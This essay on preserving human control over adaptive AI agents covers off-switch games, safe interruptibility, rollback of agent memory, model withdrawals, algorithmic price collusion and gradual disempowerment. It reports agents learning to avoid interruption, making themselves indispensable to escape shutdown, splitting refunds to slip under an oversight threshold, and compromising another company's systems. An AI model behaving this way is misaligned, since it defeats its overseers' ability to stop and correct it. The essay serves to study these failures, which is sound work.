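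1. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the system to stop. An obedient system does so, and the expected result is the one that stopping gives.
2. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping.
3. The expected result is therefore never worse than that of always stopping, and caution puts that at zero or above.

$$E[U] \ge E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

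The guarantee covers only the average, so a single week can still go badly.

Caution is easy to overlook because an agent can obey every order and still leave its owner worse off. Suppose each week at the shop is equally likely to be good or bad. Compared with never having installed the agent, the shop gains $2,000 in a good week and loses $6,000 in a bad one. The manager knows every Monday which kind of week it will be, and the agent always stops when told to. Only the cost of going without the agent for a week varies.

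| Cost of stopping for a week | What the manager does in a bad week | Average result per week |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Stops the agent | +$1,000 |
| $1,000 | Stops the agent | +$500 |
| $4,000 | Stops the agent | −$1,000 |
| $9,000 | Lets it run and loses $6,000 | −$2,000 |

In the last row, the off switch works, but the manager is right not to use it. Carey and Everitt point out this loophole, in which an agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because stopping it also does more harm once a shop has lost its experienced staff and its separate records.

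The second row shows that a shop can bear some cost and still have a good average. The three conditions together guarantee a good average, but not all of them are necessary. Cutting the cost from $9,000 to $1,000 improves the average by $2,500 a week, so the shop could spend up to that much on a trained clerk and a separate copy of its order records to be able to stop.

An agent that stops itself whenever stopping is best, without listening to anyone, gives the same guarantee if it is also cautious. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates a user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still ends the conversation exactly when ending it is good for them. The chatbot fails as soon as the user's wishes change and they simply want it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that only obedience and vigilance together protect people through such changes of mind, as long as the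 changes don't make people less vigilant. This is a strong reason to want a switch even on a system that is usually right.

The definitions are easier to state than to build into a system. Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of what is actually good for the person, and Carey and Everitt concede that a developer who could specify that exactly would have little need for an off switch. The conditions also permit some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would have no reason to stop it.

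### What an agent learns from being interrupted

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a goal of staying on. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors to keep it dry. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work, which unintentionally gives the robot more reason to stay inside.

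Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small task, which we can picture as a robot working in a shop. The robot earns 0.9 points for each round it spends sorting stock in the storeroom. It earns 1 point for going out to the shop floor and 1 point for each later round of work there, but staff interrupt it half the time on the floor, and an interrupted round earns nothing. Each point counts half as much as one earned a round earlier.

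The robot keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every round it moves the estimate towards a target. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount of one half. Q-learning uses the best action $a'$ available in the new situation, whether or not the robot gets to take it. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, including one that a person forces on the robot.

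| | Value of staying in the storeroom | Value of going to the shop floor | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2 | To go out |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | At most 1.75 | To stay where nobody interrupts it |

Staying in the storeroom forever is worth 1.8 points. With Q-learning, going out is worth 2 points, which is 1 now plus half of the 2 that uninterrupted work would bring. With Sarsa, going out is worth 1 point now and, because of the interruptions, 0.25 for the next round. All later rounds together would add 0.5 if nobody interrupted the robot again, so the total is at most 1.75, and the Sarsa robot never goes where people can stop it.

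Sarsa needs a small repair. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the repaired version, like Q-learning, eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so people can't interrupt it every time at the start. It also assumes that the designers chose the right rewards, but the shop chose the wrong ones.

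The refund agent's memory has a weakness similar to Sarsa's. Suppose the manager pauses the agent whenever it offers a customer more than $80. Those customers get no answer and leave no stars, so the software never stores the replies. It does store an $80 refund followed by a second one of $70, because nobody interrupted that conversation. After a few months, the agent has learned to split refunds into amounts that don't trigger a pause. Leaving interrupted conversations out of the data doesn't solve this, since the shop's software already leaves them out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing them is itself likely to introduce a bias.

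Orseau and Armstrong didn't establish whether every algorithm can be repaired so easily. One example they give is policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. Developers mostly use policy search methods when they train language models by trial and error, so the proofs don't apply to today's agents without further work. They also leave open what an agent should do about interruptions it can foresee. If the shop pauses its agent at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should accept the pause and avoid promising a customer an answer at 2:05.

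### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong's method makes an agent learn as though interruptions didn't happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead looked for conditions under which an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action. Its only goal is to do what is good for a human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

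If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for the human's decision. The human blocks the action only when it would do harm, and in that case being off serves the robot's own goal better. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can lose by waiting. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the action either gains or loses the human $10, and the human makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability.

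| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never wrong | Waiting, human wrong 20% of the time | Waiting, human wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $4 | $7 | $5 | $3 |
| 95% | $9 | $9.50 | $7.50 | $5.50 |
| 100% | $10 | $10 | $8 | $6 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by waiting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot. A robot that is 70% sure defers to a human who errs 20% of the time, while one that is 95% sure does not. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never errs, and any human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

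The original game assumes more plausibly that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's estimate of the action's value then has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

$E[\dot\pi]$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as the action gets better, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the human's decision is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the decision depends strongly on the facts, and less when the human overrules the robot more or less at random. Sometimes the robot is right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

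Designers can't simply make a robot very uncertain, because it would then choose badly. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has many options. An adaptive agent can also lose its reason to defer over time. After thousands of complaints its estimates become more certain, whether or not they are right, while a tired manager's decisions become less reliable, and both changes reduce $\Delta$.

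Later research has settled some of the questions the game left open. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value and only the human knows that value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But the proof relies on the human and the robot having the same starting assumptions, which is unlikely in practice, according to the paper. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent with wrong starting assumptions about what people value may ignore their instructions just when they most need to correct it.

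Carey and Everitt also review designs that make an agent indifferent to shutdown, usually by giving it a compensating reward. Such an agent has no reason to press the shutdown button or to stop people from pressing it, but it may also have no reason to keep the button working, and it may create helper agents that nobody can stop. A later variant fixes the helper problem but still doesn't give the agent a reason to inform people properly. When Carey and Everitt wrote, no earlier proposal worked in all the plausible toy examples, and their own method requires the agent to understand what vigilance and caution mean.

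Companies can also write the requirement down as a rule. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a rule doesn't depend on how certain the model is, which is an advantage over the game. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it. Even if a model did follow it, customers would still have to notice when to stop the model and be able to manage without it.

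### Going back to an earlier version

Returning to an earlier version is fairly easy when only the developer changes a system. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The company knew which version had come before and could restore it whole.

What an adaptive agent learns in one place spreads to others, so there is no clear boundary around what must be undone. Suppose that in June a shop's manager restores the agent's memory from a March copy to remove a lesson about disappointed customers. This does not change the agent's opening instructions, which by then also contain the lesson. It also does not change any program the agent has written that uses the lesson to calculate goodwill payments. If the agent sent a summary to the warehouse's agent, that agent may still be applying the lesson to damaged stock.

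Chen and colleagues say a rollback may have to cover the original entry, summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared documents and material the agent has sent outside. They advise isolating a suspect entry and recording what came from it before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the other affected material. In SkillJack, an attack they cite, an agent keeps a skill even after someone deletes the record it came from.

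Repairing the system is also harder than attacking it, because an attacker needs only one route that works, while the person doing the repair has to close every route through which the lesson could return. If the lesson sits in five places and the manager has a 90% chance of finding it in each, the chance of finding all five is about 59%. A week without problems afterwards proves little, because a leftover copy may do nothing until a customer asks a question that triggers it. Chen and colleagues conclude that people can claim recovery only for the copies they have found, and should state which places they couldn't inspect.

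Evidence that such repairs work is sparse. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of safety tests for agents. Nearly all directly tested whether something an agent had stored or learned affected its later behaviour. None directly tested rollback, though two tested it in part. None tested whether a user could challenge what an agent had stored. The survey reports some success with SafeEvolve, a system that retires unsafe skills. Agents stopped retrieving the retired skills in tests, but the tests didn't show whether anyone could repair everything the agents had already derived from those skills.

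Even a complete rollback may not last. If the shop restores the March agent and keeps rewarding it with stars, the agent may well reach the same state by September, so the manager also has to change what it learns from. Rolling back also discards every useful reply stored since March, so a manager may put it off until the damage is large. Frequent backups reduce that loss if someone can tell which backup was the last good one.

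None of this recovers the money. The shop can pay its supplier back if it kept delivery records showing which refunds weren't owed. It could ask customers to return their refunds, but it would recover only some of the money and would lose some customers. Reversing most real-world effects means compensating people or making a correction, and both cost more the longer the agent has been running.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

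OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how hard stopping a system can be on people who don't control the decision. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other tasks, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts show that some people had built their work around the model and had no replacement ready, a situation that caution is meant to prevent. Because the posts came from only 381 accounts, we can't tell from them how common such dependence or attachment was.

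OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the restored GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate it. But two weeks' notice and six months with alternatives available had evidently made the model much easier to withdraw.

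Returning to an earlier version also became harder for customers. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API, but Wu found that on 17 February the company removed the option that tracked ChatGPT's latest version of GPT-4o and offered no fixed copy of that version. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024, so a business that had tuned its work to the 2025 version could return only to an older GPT-4o.

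GPT-4o didn't rewrite itself, so the case tests the power to withdraw a model but provides little evidence about stopping an adaptive one. An agent that had also spent a year learning each customer's habits would probably be harder to replace.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can also stop a model, at least when it runs on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). It announced that it had done so the same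 day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order took effect quickly, but it affected far more people than it named because Anthropic had no narrower way to carry it out. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. The government then eased the restriction in steps. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that some "trusted" domestic organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it wasn't immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

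The 18-day stop interrupted access to the models but didn't return anything to an earlier state. Any code that customers had already accepted from the models stayed in their products. The episode also tested only whether the company would obey, since the models had no part in the decision.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Nobody could repeat the June order with a model whose weights are public. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can take down the download page, publish a corrected version or change the licence for later releases, but none of this deletes the copies people already have, and there is no complete list of who has them.

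People who run a published model can stop their own copies, but nobody can stop all the copies at once. If the refund agent runs on such a model, the shop can switch it off and restore its own backup without involving other shops. But when researchers discover a dangerous fault in the model, the developer has to persuade each user to replace it, and those who want to exploit the fault will keep the old version.

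Publishing weights also protects users from the kind of loss that GPT-4o's users suffered. A shop with its own copy can keep a tested version for years, whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. Because nobody can recall that copy, the shop can reliably return to an earlier model. But it can't restore an earlier agent from the weights alone, because they never included the memory, tools and instructions that have changed since March.

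## What users, companies, governments and the public can still change

A shop that keeps its own copy of a model can stop its refund agent at any time, but the supplier who pays for the refunds can't, and neither can the customers. To compare what different people can still do, we need a measure that applies to all of them. As a working definition, a party's steering capacity over an outcome is the largest change in the outcome's probability that the party can cause by an action it knows of, can afford and can take in time:

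$$S_p(o) = \max_{a \in A_p} P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) - P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a_0))$$

Here $o$ is an outcome that party $p$ wants, $A_p$ is the set of actions that meet the three conditions, and $a_0$ means carrying on as before. If the party wants to prevent something, $o$ is the outcome in which it doesn't happen.

Suppose the manager and the supplier both want a correct month, in which the shop pays nearly all the refunds it owes and refunds at most 10% of customers who are owed nothing. Switching the agent off wouldn't achieve this, because customers who are owed money would get none. Some customers, however, want money off that the shop doesn't owe them. The table gives invented figures for two moments. In the first, the faulty lesson about late parcels is one line in the agent's memory. In the second, the software has widened the lesson and copied it into the opening instructions. The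 manager doesn't know that the software does this.

| Party and best action | Before the agent's rules changed | After |
|---|---|---|
| The manager deletes the lesson from the memory | 30% to 90%, or 60 points | 5% to 15%, or 10 points |
| The supplier sends the manager a list of doubtful deductions | 30% to 60%, or 30 points | 5% to 10%, or 5 points |
| A customer who is owed nothing sounds disappointed instead of just asking | 15% to 25%, or 10 points | 20% to 60%, or 40 points |

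The supplier can only act through the manager, who follows up such a list half the time, so the supplier's capacity is always half the manager's. When the manager loses 50 points, the supplier loses 25, even though their contract stays the same. The customer gains 30 points over the same period.

The manager loses control mostly because they don't know that lessons can move into the opening instructions. If the software's documentation explained this, the manager could delete both copies of a lesson and raise the chance of a correct month from 5% to, say, 80%. That would give the manager 75 points of steering capacity, 65 more than without the explanation.

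It is also more than the 60 points the manager had at the start, when the shop was in a better position. Steering capacity measures how much difference someone can make, so it can rise simply because things will go badly if nobody acts. The table therefore includes the probabilities themselves. Steering capacity doesn't measure whether people will see a reason to use it.

### What each party can do, and what it learns too late

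A customer can complain, ask the card company to reverse a payment or shop elsewhere, but these actions mostly affect that customer's own case. Ratings do more because the agent learns from them, but they don't count towards the steering capacity of customers who don't know this. When the shop let the agent decide individual refunds, customers lost a clerk who could listen to an unusual story and make an exception. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses knows only about their own refusal. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of conversations to notice that the agent refuses a whole group, such as people who write short messages.

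Users have more influence when they act together. In August 2025, protests over the removal of GPT-4o brought the model back within days. Those protests depended on everyone losing the same model on the same day. Users of an adaptive agent may each notice a different change at a different time, which makes it harder for them to find a common complaint.

The shop has the most settings to choose from, but it doesn't know how to use them because its staff no longer review whether it owed each refund or approve which lessons the agent keeps. It learns about the faulty lesson from the refund bill, after it has paid. It can also switch to another company's software, though this gets more expensive each month as its order records and working habits come to depend on the agent.

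The developer can reach far more people. If 10,000 shops use its model and nine in ten managers keep the default settings, the developer's choice of defaults determines how the agent works in 9,000 shops. But each shop's agent becomes slightly different as its memory builds up. Testing the model as released won't show how it behaves with a year of one shop's stored replies, and the developer doesn't have the delivery records. It will probably learn of the problem from complaints, and customers who are pleased with the agent will be slow to complain.

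Governments can change everyone else's incentives. They can fine a shop, make a developer liable or, as in June 2026, force a model's withdrawal. But they are slow, and an 18-month inquiry into an agent that updates its memory every night will end about 550 updates after it began. Letting regulators approve a range of changes in advance, as EU and FDA rules do, partly solves this problem, but only for products that regulators examine.

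Controlling what companies build also gets harder as more of them become able to build it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that within two years a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, a government that wanted to supervise every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise individual citizens. Supervising only the strongest models of the day stays feasible for longer, but it would miss a refund agent that runs on a weaker model.

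People outside the arrangement often have the fewest options. The supplier can phone, sue or stop selling to the shop, but it never got to make a decision during the agent's work and learns about the refunds from deductions. Even a technology company can be in this position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

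In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts found the same mismatch across many kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the wider public most vulnerable, but thought developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies were most responsible for reducing the risks. It was a Delphi study, so the experts could revise their ratings after seeing the group's answers and reasons. One wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said that competition gives laboratories and governments limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety.

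The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating could mean that a party is able to act or only that it ought to. MIT also notes that the same mismatch between exposure and responsibility is normal in other fields. Passengers are most exposed to an air crash, for example, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. In aviation, enforced standards and liability connect the two groups, but for AI such arrangements are new or missing.

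Outsiders often had little control to lose. A tenant rejected by a letting agent in 1990 seldom learned why, and a supplier may have had no more say over a clerk's mistakes than over a program's. But the supplier in the invented example did lose some control, because phoning the manager used to work.

### Prices that nobody agreed

Programs that learn to set prices show how people can lose control of an outcome without anyone choosing it or resisting it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two competing firms each left pricing to Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, and customers bought more from the cheaper firm. The programs could see the prices from the previous round and tried to earn as much as possible over time.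 They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The study measured the result as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled down, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.85 in the main example. With three firms the score fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

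To find out how the programs kept prices high, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the old level. In an invented example, two petrol stations each earn $100 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns $150 that day, but its rival then does the same, and both earn $60 a day for the next five days. The first station gains $50 on the day of the cut and loses $200 over the following five. A program that has this experience often enough learns not to cut its price.

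The main weakness of the simulation was how slowly the programs learned. In the main example, learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, and real customers and costs don't stay the same for that long. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to compete with rivals it hadn't trained against.

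*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from real markets by studying German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Stations that had probably adopted it raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it.

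Better estimates of demand alone would not easily explain this pattern, because stations without a local rival should then have gained too. The delay is also consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer who used the software and couldn't examine how it worked, so they couldn't observe that learning directly.

Language models appear to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents wrote down plans and lessons to read in the next round, so they adapted while their weights stayed fixed. They settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went, though none of the instructions mentioned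 cooperating with a rival. A business owner could write instructions that raise prices for customers without realizing they would do so.

Drivers are unlikely to resist. If a German station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin would add about €1.10 to a 50-litre tank. A driver would hardly notice this among ordinary changes in the price of oil, and going to the station across the road wouldn't help if it used similar software. The station owner has more control and can switch the software off, but has no reason to, because it raises profits. Both owners chose to buy the software without choosing the price that resulted from the two programs interacting.

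Competition law mostly doesn't cover this because it bans agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law covers agreements and "concerted practices". Firms that merely watch each other's prices and respond independently are generally within the law, since a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices posted across the road. Calvano and colleagues' programs only watched and responded, without exchanging messages, so an investigator would find no agreement between the firms.

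California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommended prices. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents between competing owners. Both laws help where one company's software advises many competitors, but neither clearly covers two firms whose separate programs have each learned that price cuts are unprofitable.

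A government could instead regulate how prices move or what programs do in tests. In 2011, Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, a rule that applies whether or not the stations have agreed on prices. Regulators could also require sellers of pricing software to run it against copies of itself and measure $\Delta$ before release. They would have to repeat the test for software that keeps learning, and a good score against copies wouldn't guarantee a good score against a rival's program. The test would still give regulators evidence to act on before drivers paid higher prices.

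### When institutions need people less

When petrol prices rise, drivers keep their other powers, such as voting, striking or starting a business. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken those powers as well.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
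2. AI can take over more and more of these roles, often because it does them better or more cheaply.
3. As the need for people falls, so does the pressure to treat them well, even if their legal rights stay the same.
4. The losses reinforce each other. A company that depends less on workers can use its wealth to influence laws, for instance, and a government that depends less on taxes from wages has less reason to stop it.
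5. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, so people may lose influence over all three without anyone deciding that they should, and may be unable to get it back.

Strikes show how the third step would work. Workers who produce 80% of a company's output can shut it down by striking. If their share falls to 8%, they have the same right to strike, but the company can wait them out, so striking gives them very little steering capacity.

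None of this requires a hostile AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that the risk could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without a sudden leap in what AI can do. Chin and colleagues summarise a related scheme in which Bales (2024) separates AI systems into three groups: those that exercise power over people, those that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and those that play the main role in deciding humanity's future. The pricing programs belong to the second group, and gradual disempowerment could lead from the second to the third.

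The thesis is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured the whole process. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, since political scientists have long argued that governments that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and so answer to them less. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong institutions. If so, the institutions people build while they still have leverage matter a great deal.

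The experts in the Delphi study rated each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took reasonable, affordable precautions. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the collapse of democratic norms. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that diminish human control. It was not among the five risks they put above 10% under those conditions, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%. Specialists in AI risk are probably more worried than most people, and they have no past cases on which to base such an estimate. A slow loss of influence is also hard to fit into a five-year forecast, so the rating is weak evidence about the longer process that Kulveit and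 colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that it imagines people sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, people respond to what they believe a technology will do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. They may organise against AI long before it has displaced them, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. The most serious upheaval might come from the expectation of very powerful AI, a possibility he calls a social singularity.

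This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the default future. Organised movements have often changed how societies used a technology, and there is no obvious reason to expect none this time. But resistance requires leverage, and under the disempowerment thesis, people lose it over time. A strike in the early years of automation could win guarantees that one twenty years later could not. Jedlička also lists emotional attachment among the forces that will shape events, but attachment can work in AI's favour, as it did when people protested to keep GPT-4o. People also have to notice a harm before they can resist it, and they are unlikely to notice one as small as an extra euro on a tank of petrol.

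Another objection is that people don't need to be useful to have power. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet they own property, vote in large numbers and get much of what they want. A society in which AI does most of the work could give everyone a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves, and that most of the world's population owns very little. For people to keep power without working, ownership would have to be broad, and governments would have to obey elections even when they could get away with ignoring them.

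AI might also strengthen the people it affects. The shop's supplier could have its own agent compare every deduction with the courier's records and write to the manager the same day. The supplier would find out sooner, but a faster complaint changes little if the manager's edits no longer change how the refund agent behaves. The critics show that disempowerment isn't inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues would presumably agree, since they propose research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it. They disagree about whether opposition will arise by itself, and whether it will arise early enough.

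### Changing things early enough

David Collingridge described this problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Others call this Collingridge's dilemma.

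An adaptive system can shorten the early period for each new fault. Suppose the shop's software takes four days to copy a new lesson from the memory into the opening instructions, and the manager can remove it easily only before then. If lessons appear at random times, the chance that a regular check falls within those four days depends on how often the manager checks:

| Interval between checks | Lesson spreads in 4 days | Lesson spreads in 2 days |
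|---|---|---|
| A month | 13% | 7% |
| A week | 57% | 29% |
| A day | 100% | 100% |

If an agent adapts twice as fast, the manager is half as likely to catch the lesson in time, unless the manager already checks every day or two. What the manager learned about last month's agent also goes out of date, so the dilemma starts again each time the agent changes itself. A car's faults, by contrast, stay the same from month to month, so what engineers learn about them remains useful.

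In another way, adaptive software is easier to change than the technologies Collingridge had in mind, because a company can restore last month's version of a program but not of a motorway. Software also leaves records that can reveal a fault early, and a company can test a change on a copy before using it. The arrangements around the agent are mostly what become hard to reverse, such as staff departures and contracts that depend on it running, and that happens with fixed software too. So adaptivity clearly leaves less time to catch a single fault, but it's less clear that it leaves a society less time to decide how to use the technology. The petrol stations are a warning about both, because researchers published the first measurements in 2020, three years after the pricing software spread, and by then many stations relied on it.

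Making companies report problems sooner can gain time. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline gives the authorities up to 12 more days to warn others. Pooling reports should also help, since no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But a deadline starts only when a developer notices an incident. The laws also concern severe harm from the most capable models, so nobody would have to report a refund agent that had started giving refunds too freely or a gradual rise in a petrol price.

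Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct, since people will make mistakes about them whatever they do. When it is too late for that, Bernardi and colleagues suggest reducing the harm a technology does without changing the technology. Society can make a harmful use harder or more costly, limit the damage when it happens anyway, or repair the effects afterwards. Their examples include gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They compare this approach with road safety in Britain, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths while people kept driving.

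The supplier could do something similar without understanding the refund agent. A new contract could let the shop deduct a refund only if it attaches the courier's own delivery record, and require it to repay any deduction that turns out to be wrong. These terms would protect the supplier whatever the agent learned next, because they restrict the shop's deductions, not the agent. The supplier would have to ask for them while the shop still needs the lamps it supplies.

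## Does more adaptivity mean less control?

The supplier's contract terms would work however fast the refund agent changed, but most ways of controlling an agent work less well when it learns faster. It is tempting to conclude that control always falls as adaptivity rises. The argument has four premises:

1. The more a system changes itself, the more its behaviour rests on internal states that no human chose or examined.
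2. To control a system, people must notice and correct its changes at least as fast as those changes start to matter.
3. Human attention doesn't grow with the speed and number of the systems.
4. The people who run the systems are under pressure not to slow them down.

Therefore, control falls as adaptivity rises.

All four premises were true of the shop by June. But the conclusion is about adaptive systems in general, and people have challenged each premise.

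### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The point about speed goes back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he worried that people would understand their machines too late, though he granted that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. A driver may see a wall and brake but still hit it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

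Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because their limbs send back no information about their position. Similarly, a working off switch may not help the owner if the machine works too fast for them to know when to press it.

Wiener also thought learning made the problem worse. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them, and he concluded that they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

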